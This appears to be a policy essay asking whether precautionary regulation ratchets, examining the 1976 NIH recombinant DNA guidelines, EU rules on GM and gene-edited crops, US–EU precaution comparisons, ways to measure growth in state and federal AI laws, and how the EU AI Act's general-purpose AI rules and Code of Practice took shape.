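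The NIH issued its full guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of containment, and the highest required airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, created its own committee to inspect experiments at its universities. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, Fredrickson's staff at the NIH drafted the first and mildest bill, which would have overridden local rules and then expired. More ambitious bills soon displaced it, but Congress could not agree on any.

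Meanwhile the evidence became more reassuring. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists concluded that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. Experiments with *E. coli* had also caused no known harm. In January 1979, after the strictest rules had been in force for two and a half years, the NIH eased the containment rules for these experiments. A year later it eased them again for some work with K-12, which scientists used in about 80 percent of studies, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

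### Why the guidelines loosened

Research never stopped completely. At Asilomar, a group studying animal DNA had noticed that only the experiments they feared could show whether the fear was justified, so a permanent ban would have kept them from finding out. Containment let most of the work continue at greater expense, and each uneventful year was evidence that the rules were too strict.

The NIH could also act on this evidence without waiting for Congress. Fredrickson, who became its director in 1975, had insisted on guidelines instead of laws partly because guidelines are easier to revise. The advisory committee discussed each proposed change and the public's comments in an open meeting, and the director then decided. If one of the twelve bills had passed, scientists might have had to persuade Congress to amend it, and its members then disagreed about nearly every aspect of the subject.

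The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the NIH had a conflict of interest because it both funded and regulated the research. This may well have made the NIH more eager to relax the rules. The committee gained 14 new members at the end of 1978, six of them not biologists, but only after the government insisted on lay members. Still, the National Library of Medicine reports that three decades of this research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic germ, so relaxing the rules was probably right even if the NIH had a selfish reason to do it.

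Luck also mattered. If a laboratory worker had caught a serious illness from an altered bacterium in 1977, Congress would have found it much easier to agree on a bill, even if the accident had not shown that the research was generally dangerous.

As the rules loosened, the committee's scope grew. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* describes the committee's work as "winding down" by 1982, when the report *Splicing Life* suggested that it review proposals to put genes into people. The committee agreed, and examined its first such trial in 1989. That looks like mission creep, though gene therapy did raise new dangers, and one patient died in a trial in 1999. The wider role didn't last either. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* recounts that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) limited these reviews to selected trials in 2016, after outside experts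 advised it to concentrate on truly novel ones. In 2018 the NIH proposed removing the committee's role from the guidelines altogether.

The 1976 guidelines were an overshoot, not a ratchet, under the three-part test. The NIH made them strict without evidence of harm and relaxed them once there was evidence of safety.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European law on genetically modified (GM) crops stayed strict for much longer. Under legislation from 2001, a company needs a risk assessment and an authorisation before selling a GM plant in the European Union. It must also label the product and make it traceable, and national governments may still ban farmers from growing the crop.

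In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this legislation also covered plants made by newer methods of changing DNA, including gene editing. These methods can make a small change at a chosen point in a plant's own DNA, sometimes one that could have arisen naturally. The court was interpreting existing law, and its ruling did not rest on new evidence that edited plants were harmful. In practice, though, the ruling widened the scope of the rules, because companies that had hoped their plants were exempt now faced the full GM requirements.

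The EU's legislators took eight years to undo this. National governments asked the European Commission for a study in 2019. The Commission published it in 2021 and proposed a new law in 2023. Parliament and the national governments adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then edited plants remain under the old rules.

The regulation divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Officials must verify that a plant qualifies, but the company no longer needs an authorisation or a risk assessment before selling it. Inf'OGM, a French organisation, objects that governments will be unable to ban these crops and that nobody will monitor their effects once they are on sale. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026)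 compares the treatment of category 1 to the rules in England, which passed its own law on gene editing in 2023.

All other edited plants fall into category 2 and stay under the GM rules, with some modifications. So does any plant edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the change to its DNA. The regulation does not relax the rules for crops that contain genes from unrelated species, the usual meaning of "GM". Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the reform the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. That may be true, but only because so little had changed before it. The reform moves some plants out of a strict system that remains largely in place.

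The reform also picked up provisions on other subjects, so evidently even a law meant to loosen rules can accumulate new ones. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) lists duties to declare relevant patents, label seed bags and monitor whether the plants help make farming sustainable. Organic farmers may not use edited plants of either category.

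These provisions may explain why evidence about safety did less to loosen the crop rules than the DNA guidelines. The guidelines were meant to prevent one kind of accident, and experiments could show that it was unlikely. The crop rules also serve people who want to farm organically, know what they are buying or limit the power of patent holders, and a study that finds a plant safe to eat does not address those concerns.

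### A random sample of risks

In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) set out to test a popular theory, proposed by the political scientist David Vogel, that America was more precautionary than Europe until the 1980s and that Europe then overtook it. Earlier researchers had mostly argued about this from a few well-known disputes, such as the one over GM food, and Hammitt and Wiener's team tried to avoid the bias of relying on famous cases.

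Hammitt and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, removed duplicates and entries for other regions, and drew 100 at random from the 2,878 distinct risks that remained. For every year from 1970 to 2004, a risk scored +1 if Europe regulated it more strictly, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers couldn't tell. Two researchers scored each risk separately, then resolved disagreements. They rated their confidence in each score so that doubtful scores could count for less.

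The average over the whole period was close to zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to America after about 1990, but by 2004 its lead was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The individual risks followed many different paths:

| Relative strictness, 1970–2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 |
| One side stricter throughout | 20 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
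| America became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Moved back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no information on regulation at all.

*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two others, extended this research. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in a synthesis with the same title, report its conclusion that neither side is more precautionary overall, because each is cautious about some risks and relaxed about others. This counts against the idea that a government that adopts precaution for one risk will end up applying it to every risk.

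The scores cannot show whether precaution rose over time, however, because they only compare two places. If Europe and America had both tightened every rule each year at the same pace, every score would be 0. Europe's relative strictness could rise because Europe tightened a rule or because America loosened one. Even where relative strictness moved back and forth, there could still have been a ratchet, since two governments that only tightened their rules could keep overtaking each other. The researchers also scored laws as written, not as enforced, so they would have missed the kind of growth that happened under ALARA. Their study does offer critics and supporters of precaution a better method, which someone could use to compare each rule with its own earlier versions.

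### How many precautions were needless?

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) reviews 88 cases in which someone had accused a government of acting against a risk that did not exist, and classifies only four as false positives. To count, a case needed an official measure against a suspected risk, followed by evidence giving "high confidence", defined as at least 67 percent, that the risk was not real.

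Hansen and Tickner describe the other 84 cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter for the European Environment Agency. They judged the risk to be real in about a third of the 88 cases, including acid rain, and thought the evidence was still unsettled in another third, including mobile phones. In some of the rest, the government had never acted, as with the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism. In others, the critics had overlooked a second danger or confused a rule's side effect with a mistake about the risk.

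The four false positives were all American:

- In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force. It came back, but did much less damage.
- In 1976 the government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 the government required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats. Later research suggested that the mechanism does not operate in people, and the government dropped the warning.
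- In 1968 regulators withdrew permission to preserve canned bacon with radiation, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization found irradiated food safe in 1981, and the FDA began approving more uses in 1983.

Only saccharin and irradiation involved restrictions on a product or technology, which is what the ratchet claim is about.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, accuses Hansen and colleagues of calling risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He says they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, for example by taking an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. The criticism is serious because a government could justify almost any rule by that standard. Cambridge Network also carries a complaint that the choice of confidence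 level was subjective.

The figure of four in 88 is also a poor estimate of how often precaution goes wrong. Most of the cases came from a handful of books and articles attacking health scares, so, like nuclear power and drugs, they are not a random sample. More importantly, Hansen and Tickner examined whether each risk existed, while the ratchet claim is usually about rules that require too much even where the risk is real, as critics say ALARA did. Hansen and Tickner classify nuclear power as a case where critics defined the risk too narrowly, because those critics ignored radioactive waste and the plants' high costs. Hansen and Tickner do not consider whether safety rules had helped to cause those costs.

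All four mistaken measures ended, but this may be only weak evidence against the ratchet. Hansen and Tickner count a measure as a false positive only if regulators as well as scientists generally agree that the risk was not real, so they may leave out rules that an agency keeps defending against good evidence.

### What goes with relaxation

| Measure | Strict from | Eased | Who eased it | What came before |
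|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination (US) | 1976 | 1976 | Federal health agency | A rare nerve disease among vaccinated people |
| DNA guidelines (US) | 1976 | 1979 | NIH director | Experiments without harm |
| Ban on irradiated bacon (US) | 1968 | From 1983, for other foods | FDA | An international safety review |
| GM rules for edited plants (EU) | 2018 ruling | 2028, if on schedule | Parliament and national governments | A study and a legislative proposal |
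| GM rules for other crops (EU) | 2001 | Largely unchanged | – | – |

The quickest reversals came from officials who could act without a new law. The FDA also had that power but took 15 years to reverse itself on irradiation. Consumers were wary of irradiated food, and producers could kill germs in other ways, so few people had a strong reason to press for approval. Molecular biologists, by contrast, had careers that depended on the experiments the NIH was restricting, and some of them advised the people who wrote the rules.

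Officials can relax a precaution even faster when it causes visible harm. They halted the swine flu vaccination programme within months, after 107 reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, six of them fatal. This fits the theory of lopsided blame, except that here the precaution produced the visible victims.

These cases are too few to show which condition matters most, particularly because the DNA guidelines had nearly all the conditions: a specific fear that experiments could test, research that continued, officials who could revise the rules, and an organised group that wanted them revised. The EU's crop rules had a broader purpose and could be changed only with the agreement of Parliament and national governments. But rules that officials can easily loosen are usually easy to tighten too, so the flexibility that helped biologists in 1979 would have given them little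 protection from stricter rules if an experiment had gone wrong.

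## How can growth in AI regulation be measured?

The number of AI bills that states propose is poor evidence of a ratchet. In 2025, opponents of state AI laws often repeated that states had proposed more than 1,000 in a single year. That count is roughly right, but most of the bills failed, and most of those that passed put no duty on AI companies. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, warns that the costs of such proposals would fall hardest on startups. An article in Lawfare called New York's RAISE Act "just one out of 1,000 bills". Supporters of a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation also used the figure in their campaign, but the Senate dropped the ban from a spending bill that July.

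### Bill counts

MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, reports in its *2025 State of State AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 144. In 2024 they introduced 634 and enacted 99. The number of bills rose by 91 percent and the number of laws by 45 percent, so the share of bills that became law fell from about 16 to 12 percent.

The counts for 2026 diverge further. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) had listed more than 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., by 20 March, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Engine, which represents startups, puts the total for the session above 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But states had passed only 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in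 2025, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states. The legislative calendar may matter as much, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota do not hold regular sessions in even-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 12 AI laws passed in Texas alone in 2025, which equals the whole gap between the two years.

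Congress has introduced many AI bills and passed few. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, found 240 federal AI bills between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. About half dealt at least partly with setting up task forces. Stanford HAI counts 25 national AI laws in the United States from 2016 to 2025.

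The contents of the 144 state laws matter more than their number. MultiState found that 67 of them restrict deepfakes. These are hardly precautionary, since people were already using deepfakes to humiliate victims and deceive voters. Another 27 contain no mandate and instead do such things as set up a study group or allow tests of driverless cars, and 22 bind only public bodies. The other 28, about a fifth, put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI. Most of these are narrow, such as a Nevada law that stops utilities from letting AI make the final decision to cut off power in an emergency. Only two, California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are frontier AI laws.

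Double counting also inflates the number of bills introduced. In New York and several other states, lawmakers often introduce the same bill in both chambers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that the company merged New York's pairs in its list of laws but left them separate in its list of bills, which makes the share of bills enacted look lower than it was. Most legislatures hold two-year sessions, so a bill from 2025 can still be pending in 2026, and adding the two years together may count it twice.

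Some bills barely mention AI. Pham and colleagues excluded an Arizona bill about pornography whose only link to AI was one reference to facial recognition. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, went through the "1,000+" state bills of 2025 for *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*. He judged that about 40 percent were not really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest put no specific requirement on developers. That would leave about 60 of every 1,000 bills. Adler would be surprised if more than 40 or so mattered for frontier AI in a given year.

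Counts depend heavily on which bills each organisation includes. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracks only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. Consumer Federation of America (2025) cites a narrower list by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, which leaves out bills confined to one industry or use.

| Who counted | What they counted in 2025 | Bills | Laws |
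|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI, including driverless cars and budget items | 1,208 | 144 |
| NYU | AI laws, with data centre laws listed separately | – | 159 |
| Stanford HAI | Laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" | – | 150 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private-sector AI | 210 | 20 |
| Privacy professionals' association | General rules for private companies, up to July | 56 | 6 |

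The growth also appears under a narrower definition. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), also from the privacy association IAPP, reports that NCSL counted 86 bills aimed at the private sector in 2023 and 589 in 2025, almost seven times as many. Legislators became much more interested in regulating AI companies. But failed bills don't regulate anyone, and a series of them may show that the checks on new regulation are working.

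These totals also go up when governments loosen rules, which is a more serious flaw for testing the ratchet claim. Montana's "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to restrict computing, is one of Stanford HAI's examples of state AI legislation. MultiState's list of new mandates for 2025 includes a Utah law that only postponed the expiry of an older one. Stanford HAI's count of federal "AI-related regulations" rose from 1 in 2016 to 58 in 2025, but a count of this kind goes up by two if one president makes a rule and the next revokes it by executive order. The 58 include Trump's order to remove barriers to AI, another order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a rule on chip exports that his administration withdrew in May.

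### Counting "shall" and "must"

RegData, which the economists Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin developed at the Mercatus Center, measures the text of regulations instead of their number. It counts five terms that usually signal an obligation: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". It also estimates how likely each part of the federal code is to concern a given industry. A part with 200 of these terms and a 30 percent chance of concerning software would add 60 to the software industry's total. Federal regulations contained roughly 400,000 of these terms in 1970 and more than 900,000 by 2008.

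This method has two advantages over counting bills. It measures the rules currently in force, so the total falls when an agency repeals something. Anyone can also repeat the count and get the same answer. The drawback is that the five terms are a crude guide to how much a rule demands, as some invented clauses from a frontier AI law illustrate:

| Clause | Terms counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A developer shall write, follow and publish a safety framework, must report serious incidents and may not punish whistleblowers." | shall, must, may not | 3 |
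| "A developer shall file a contact form each year. The form must carry a signature, must list the required details and shall arrive by 1 March." | shall, must, must, required, shall | 5 |
| "A developer may not release a model above the compute threshold." | may not | 1 |
| "It is unlawful to release a model above the compute threshold." | none | 0 |
| "This Act shall expire after five years." | shall | 1 |

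The first clause scores 3 although it contains five duties, because one "shall" covers writing, following and publishing the framework. The contact form scores 5, although it would take an employee a few minutes. A ban that could close a company's main business scores 1 or 0, depending on its wording. If a legislature replaced the ban with the form, the law's restriction count would rise from 1 to 5 while the law became far more lenient. Even a sunset clause, which limits how long the whole law lasts, adds a point.

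These problems might average out over hundreds of thousands of pages if drafters' habits stay much the same, but they are unlikely to in a frontier AI law of a dozen pages. The method also has trouble telling real AI provisions apart. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, uses five extracts from AI rules to illustrate its classification system, and each contains one of the five terms. One extract forbids employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. Another tells the Coast Guard to keep assessing unmanned vessels. RegData would score the two as equally restrictive, though the second restricts no company.

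The count can also stay the same while a law grows. Lowering a cost threshold from $500 million to $100 million could bring many more developers under a law without adding a "must". The growth under ALARA would not have shown up in the count either.

### Labelling what laws cover

Arnold and colleagues' dataset, AGORA, records what AI laws are about. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Purdue University launched it in July 2024 with several hundred documents. CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool* now puts the total above 1,000. The documents include laws, regulations, bills and standards from several countries, though most come from the United States.

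To qualify, a document must deal with AI "directly and substantively", not just mention it in passing or in a preamble. Staff split up huge statutes, such as the annual US defence act, and enter each AI provision separately. A reader then decides which of 77 labels apply, and a second reader checks the result. The labels cover the risks a document addresses, the harms it is meant to prevent, its methods (such as audits or disclosure), its incentives for compliance and the industries it concerns. When two separate pairs of readers labelled the same 21 documents, their agreement averaged 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Some labels were much more reliable than others, with agreement ranging from 0.43 to 1.

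A researcher could use these labels to see whether laws meant to prevent catastrophe also deal with bias or jobs. But at launch each label applied to a whole document, so a long law with one sentence on bias could get the same label as a law entirely about bias. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents from AGORA, using scores that distinguish a brief mention of a risk from a proper description of measures against it. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it properly described such measures. The documents also mix enacted rules with proposals, so Hung and colleagues describe their results as a measure of attention, not of regulation.

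A language model produced those scores. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that researchers at CSET and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compared five models with six human reviewers in a pilot, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 documents. The pilot comparison used only six documents, too few to show how often the model makes mistakes on unusual ones. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that a fuller validation is still under way. The researchers have already found that the model tends to credit a document with covering a risk merely because it uses governance language.

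*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) provides firmer figures, though for speeches instead of laws. It used a language model to search speeches from 33 parliaments for those about AI and work. The model agreed with a human expert on 97.8 percent of 538 speeches. On 190 speeches that the researchers had chosen to be difficult, agreement with a second expert fell to 85.8 percent. Accretion would produce many such borderline cases, because legislators who add a clause on another subject have good reason to present it as part of the law's original subject.

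Even a small error rate in classifying provisions can look like a ratchet. If a model assigned 2 percent of provisions to unrelated subjects, it would misclassify about one provision in a 50-provision bill that dealt only with catastrophic risk. If the bill grew to 150 provisions on the same subject, the model would misclassify about three, and the bill would seem to be spreading to new subjects when it had only become longer. Researchers can guard against this by having people check every provision that the model places outside a law's original subject, which is manageable for a few dozen laws.

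### Comparing drafts

Labels show which subjects a law covers but not when each one was added. Virginia Commonwealth University found that many state AI bills from 2019 to 2024 contained provisions on fairness, privacy or workers even when these were not the bill's main concern. These provisions are evidence of accretion only if legislators added them later, since a sponsor may have written a broad bill from the start.

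Pham and colleagues use a method that could separate the two, although they applied it to different bills, not to drafts of the same one. Their software ignores sentences with fewer than ten words and scores how closely each remaining sentence in one text resembles each in the other. A score above 80 percent usually means that one sentence was copied from the other with small changes. They tested it on the federal AI Civil Rights Act of 2024 and a model bill by the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group. The bills matched almost sentence for sentence, except that the federal one lacked the model bill's part on data security.

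The same software could compare a bill as introduced with the version a committee approved. A sentence with no close match in the other version was probably added if it is in the committee's version, or deleted if it is in the original. A person or a language model can then label each change by subject.

Small edits are harder to catch. Changing "$500 million" to "$100 million" in a 120-character sentence alters one character, so the versions are about 99 percent alike and the software would treat them as the same. Replacing "shall" with "may" can turn a duty into an option, and it would also pass as a match. Anyone looking for growth therefore has to read the near matches as well as those with no match. They should also keep the full text. Pham and colleagues cut bills of more than 5,000 words down to the passages around AI keywords, which left an average of 23 percent of each. That makes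 sense for sorting bills by topic, but it could remove the unrelated clauses that someone studying accretion would look for.

### A version-by-version measure

A fair test of the ratchet claim would follow individual laws through every version, from the first draft to the latest amendment, and keep a running total of the duties and subjects added and removed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) already uses a suitable format, giving each provision its own row and noting its subject, any compute threshold and whether it is merely advisory. The paper compares countries, but the same format could be used to compare successive versions of one law.

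Here is how the record might look for an imaginary frontier AI law:

| Version | Duties added | Duties removed | Total duties | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | – | – | 10 | 1 |
| Committee draft | 5 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| Enacted | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Amended two years later | 5 | 2 | 11 | 2 |

The growth relevant to a ratchet is the rise from 8 duties to 11 after the law took effect. Comparing the first version with the last would understate that rise, because the last has only one more duty than the first. A count that stopped at the committee draft would show rapid growth, even though none of the new subjects became law. Real bills shrink too, as when Texas lawmakers removed most of the private-sector duties from their Responsible AI Governance Act before passing it in 2025.

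Additions and removals need separate columns because one amendment can contain both, and a net figure could then show no change. According to *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), the EU's AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, set new deadlines and also added prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" systems, which make fake nude images.

Adding up duties as if they were equal would repeat RegData's mistake. A better measure would record each duty's type, such as publishing a document, reporting incidents, hiring an auditor, getting permission or stopping altogether, and how many developers it covers. An amendment that replaced self-assessment with an outside audit would then count as stricter even though the number of duties stayed the same, and one that lowered a size threshold would count as wider in scope.

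The record should also show whether each provision is binding, in effect and enforced. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of how countries manage AI risks, separates binding laws in force from pending bills, laws that have not yet taken effect and "promotion acts" that impose no obligations. It also records whether an authority has opened an investigation or held a regulatory meeting about a particular AI product. To test for a ratchet, researchers would need this information for each year, along with records of fines and formal requests for documents, because officials can make a law stricter in practice or stop enforcing it without changing its text.

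The growth of AI use is harder to take into account. If a law's duties increase by 20 percent while the number of companies using AI doubles, duties per company using AI fall by 40 percent, even though each company the law covers has 20 percent more to do. Dividing by AI use would therefore make almost any law appear to shrink during a boom. Figures on AI use are more useful for explaining why legislators took up a new subject. For example, California and New York passed the first two laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and states passed 14 more in the first half of 2026. If millions of people had recently started using such chatbots, the new laws may have been a response to that growth rather than to the earlier laws.

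With these records, researchers could measure all three parts of the ratchet test. Growth is the number of additions minus the number of removals since enactment. Researchers could check whether each addition followed new evidence by comparing its date with the dates of relevant incidents and test results. Reversal is the share of added duties that lawmakers have since removed or suspended. The laws should be sampled at random, as the risks were in Hammitt and colleagues' study. Researchers would also need to wait until the laws are older, since California and New York passed their frontier AI laws only in 2025.

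## Why did the EU's rules for general-purpose AI grow during negotiations?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and are built into other companies' products. The version the EU adopted in 2024 has six articles on them. National governments began adding rules in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT then led to much broader proposals, some of which negotiators cut back. Legislators have barely changed the six articles since, but the strictest duties cover more models every year because developers keep using more computing power.

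### From exclusion to a separate chapter

The Commission, which proposes EU laws, sorted AI systems by intended use. Software that ranks job applicants was "high-risk", so its provider had to check the training data, keep records and manage risks. The provider of a spam filter had no such duties. But if a large company sold a language model and a small firm turned it into a tool for ranking job applicants, the small firm would be responsible for the training data, although only the large company had seen it.

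National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about who should carry this burden. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency and drafted its compromises, proposed to leave the large company out. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) explains that the draft treated general-purpose systems as having no "intended purpose", so the Act would apply only when somebody put one to a high-risk use.

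France reversed this in May 2022. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the new draft deleted the exclusion and gave suppliers some of the high-risk duties if their systems might end up in high-risk products. The draft's stated aim was "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain" (Council of the EU, 2022), which a government could support without fearing an AI catastrophe.

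Companies resisted the expansion. In September 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk, Time magazine reported the following year. BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, complained that broad rules for general-purpose AI contradicted the principle of regulating by risk.

In December 2022 the Council postponed the decision on how to regulate general-purpose AI. *A new approach to regulating AI* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2022) reports that, under the Council's position, the Commission would decide how to adapt the high-risk duties after a detailed impact assessment. A supplier could also avoid these duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. The Council adopted this position six days after ChatGPT's release, but the release was not the reason. *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional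 negotiations* (Agence Europe) reports that earlier Czech drafts already left the matter to the Commission.

The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. It proposed duties for every "foundation model", meaning a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, whether or not the model had a high-risk use. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts, limit energy use and register each model in an EU database.

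In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove most of this. In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, but would face no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both prominent AI startups, opposed strict rules for models. Days before the last round of talks, the three governments still rejected the compromise Spain had drafted for the Council, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

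| Text | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Duties based on use, none specific to general-purpose AI | – |
| Council draft, November 2021 | An explicit exclusion | – |
| Council draft, May 2022 | Some high-risk duties for suppliers | The exclusion |
| Council position, December 2022 | A later Commission decision on how the duties apply; an opt-out | Direct duties |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Duties for every foundation model; a copyright summary | The link to high-risk uses |
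| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Codes of conduct and model cards | Binding duties, and penalties at first |
| Deal, December 2023 | Two tiers; incident reports; a copyright policy | Risk duties for most models; database registration |

### The two tiers

Articles 51 to 56 of the final Act divide general-purpose models into two groups. Under Article 53, developers of models in both groups must write technical documentation, give the companies that build on a model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

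Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". They must reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, as the risk that the abilities of the most advanced models will cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole".

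The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model below this threshold in the upper tier because of its abilities or its number of users. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that explain how to comply.

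The deal required less of most developers than Parliament's version did. It dropped the requirement that companies with small general-purpose models reduce risks to democracy or the environment, but those companies still had to produce the paperwork. Only developers of the largest models kept serious safety duties.

### How copyright got in

Copyright entered the Act through Parliament's text of June 2023, which required developers of generative models to summarise their use of copyrighted training material. The December deal extended this duty to every general-purpose model and to all training content. It also required each developer to have a policy for obeying EU copyright law, including the opt-outs under a 2019 directive. That directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner opts out.

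These copyright provisions are a clear case of accretion. The Commission had proposed a law about product safety and fundamental rights, and copying a novel to train a chatbot does not endanger anyone's health. Legislators did have evidence of a dispute that could justify a copyright rule, because artists and the picture agency Getty Images had sued the makers of image generators in early 2023. Reopening the copyright directive would probably have taken years, so anyone who wanted quick action had a good reason to use the AI bill already under negotiation.

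### Ratchet, ChatGPT or bargaining?

France brought general-purpose AI into the Act before ChatGPT existed, so ChatGPT cannot have been the reason. The earlier motive was mostly to divide work between suppliers and customers. A 2023 Council of the EU note describes both the Council's and Parliament's provisions as attempts to distribute responsibilities more fairly.

The release of ChatGPT best explains why Parliament went further than the Council. Before the release, the Council was willing to let the Commission work out the details later. Six months after it, Parliament wanted detailed duties for the models themselves, with special provisions for those that generate text and images. ChatGPT had shown how quickly one model could reach a mass audience, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass professional exams. This was new evidence of what models could do and how widely people would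 use them, but it didn't show that a model could cause a catastrophe. It therefore supports the documentation duties better than the more ambitious parts of Parliament's text.

Bargaining explains the rules' final form. The two tiers gave Parliament a binding law and spared most developers the expensive duties. Models from France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were then far below 10^25 FLOP, which made that threshold easier for both governments to accept. Industry lobbied mainly for fewer rules. Groups representing authors and musicians lobbied for more rules on copyright, and got at least some into the law.

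The negotiations fit a ratchet poorly, because a ratchet should move in one direction and the drafts became more lenient in November 2021, December 2022 and December 2023. Volokh's slippery slope is a little more plausible, since France's draft might have made stronger rules easier to propose by putting general-purpose AI on the agenda. But Parliament did not build on the Council's article. It wrote its own, which covered models instead of systems, and after ChatGPT it would probably have done so even if Slovenia's exclusion had survived.

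### The Code of Practice

The detail left out of the Act went into the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Article 55 of the Act lists the safety duties in a few lines, while the code's safety chapter runs to about 40 pages. For example, the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code gives them two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases, which Article 55 does not mention.

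The range of risks narrowed as the drafting went on. The first draft, in November 2024, listed six kinds of systemic risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By March 2025, the only risks developers still had to assess were cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination had moved to a list of risks they could choose to consider. Members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final code still requires developers to assess those four risks for every model in the upper tier. It partly addresses the objection by also requiring them to check whether the model creates other systemic risks, and discrimination is among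 the subjects they should look at.

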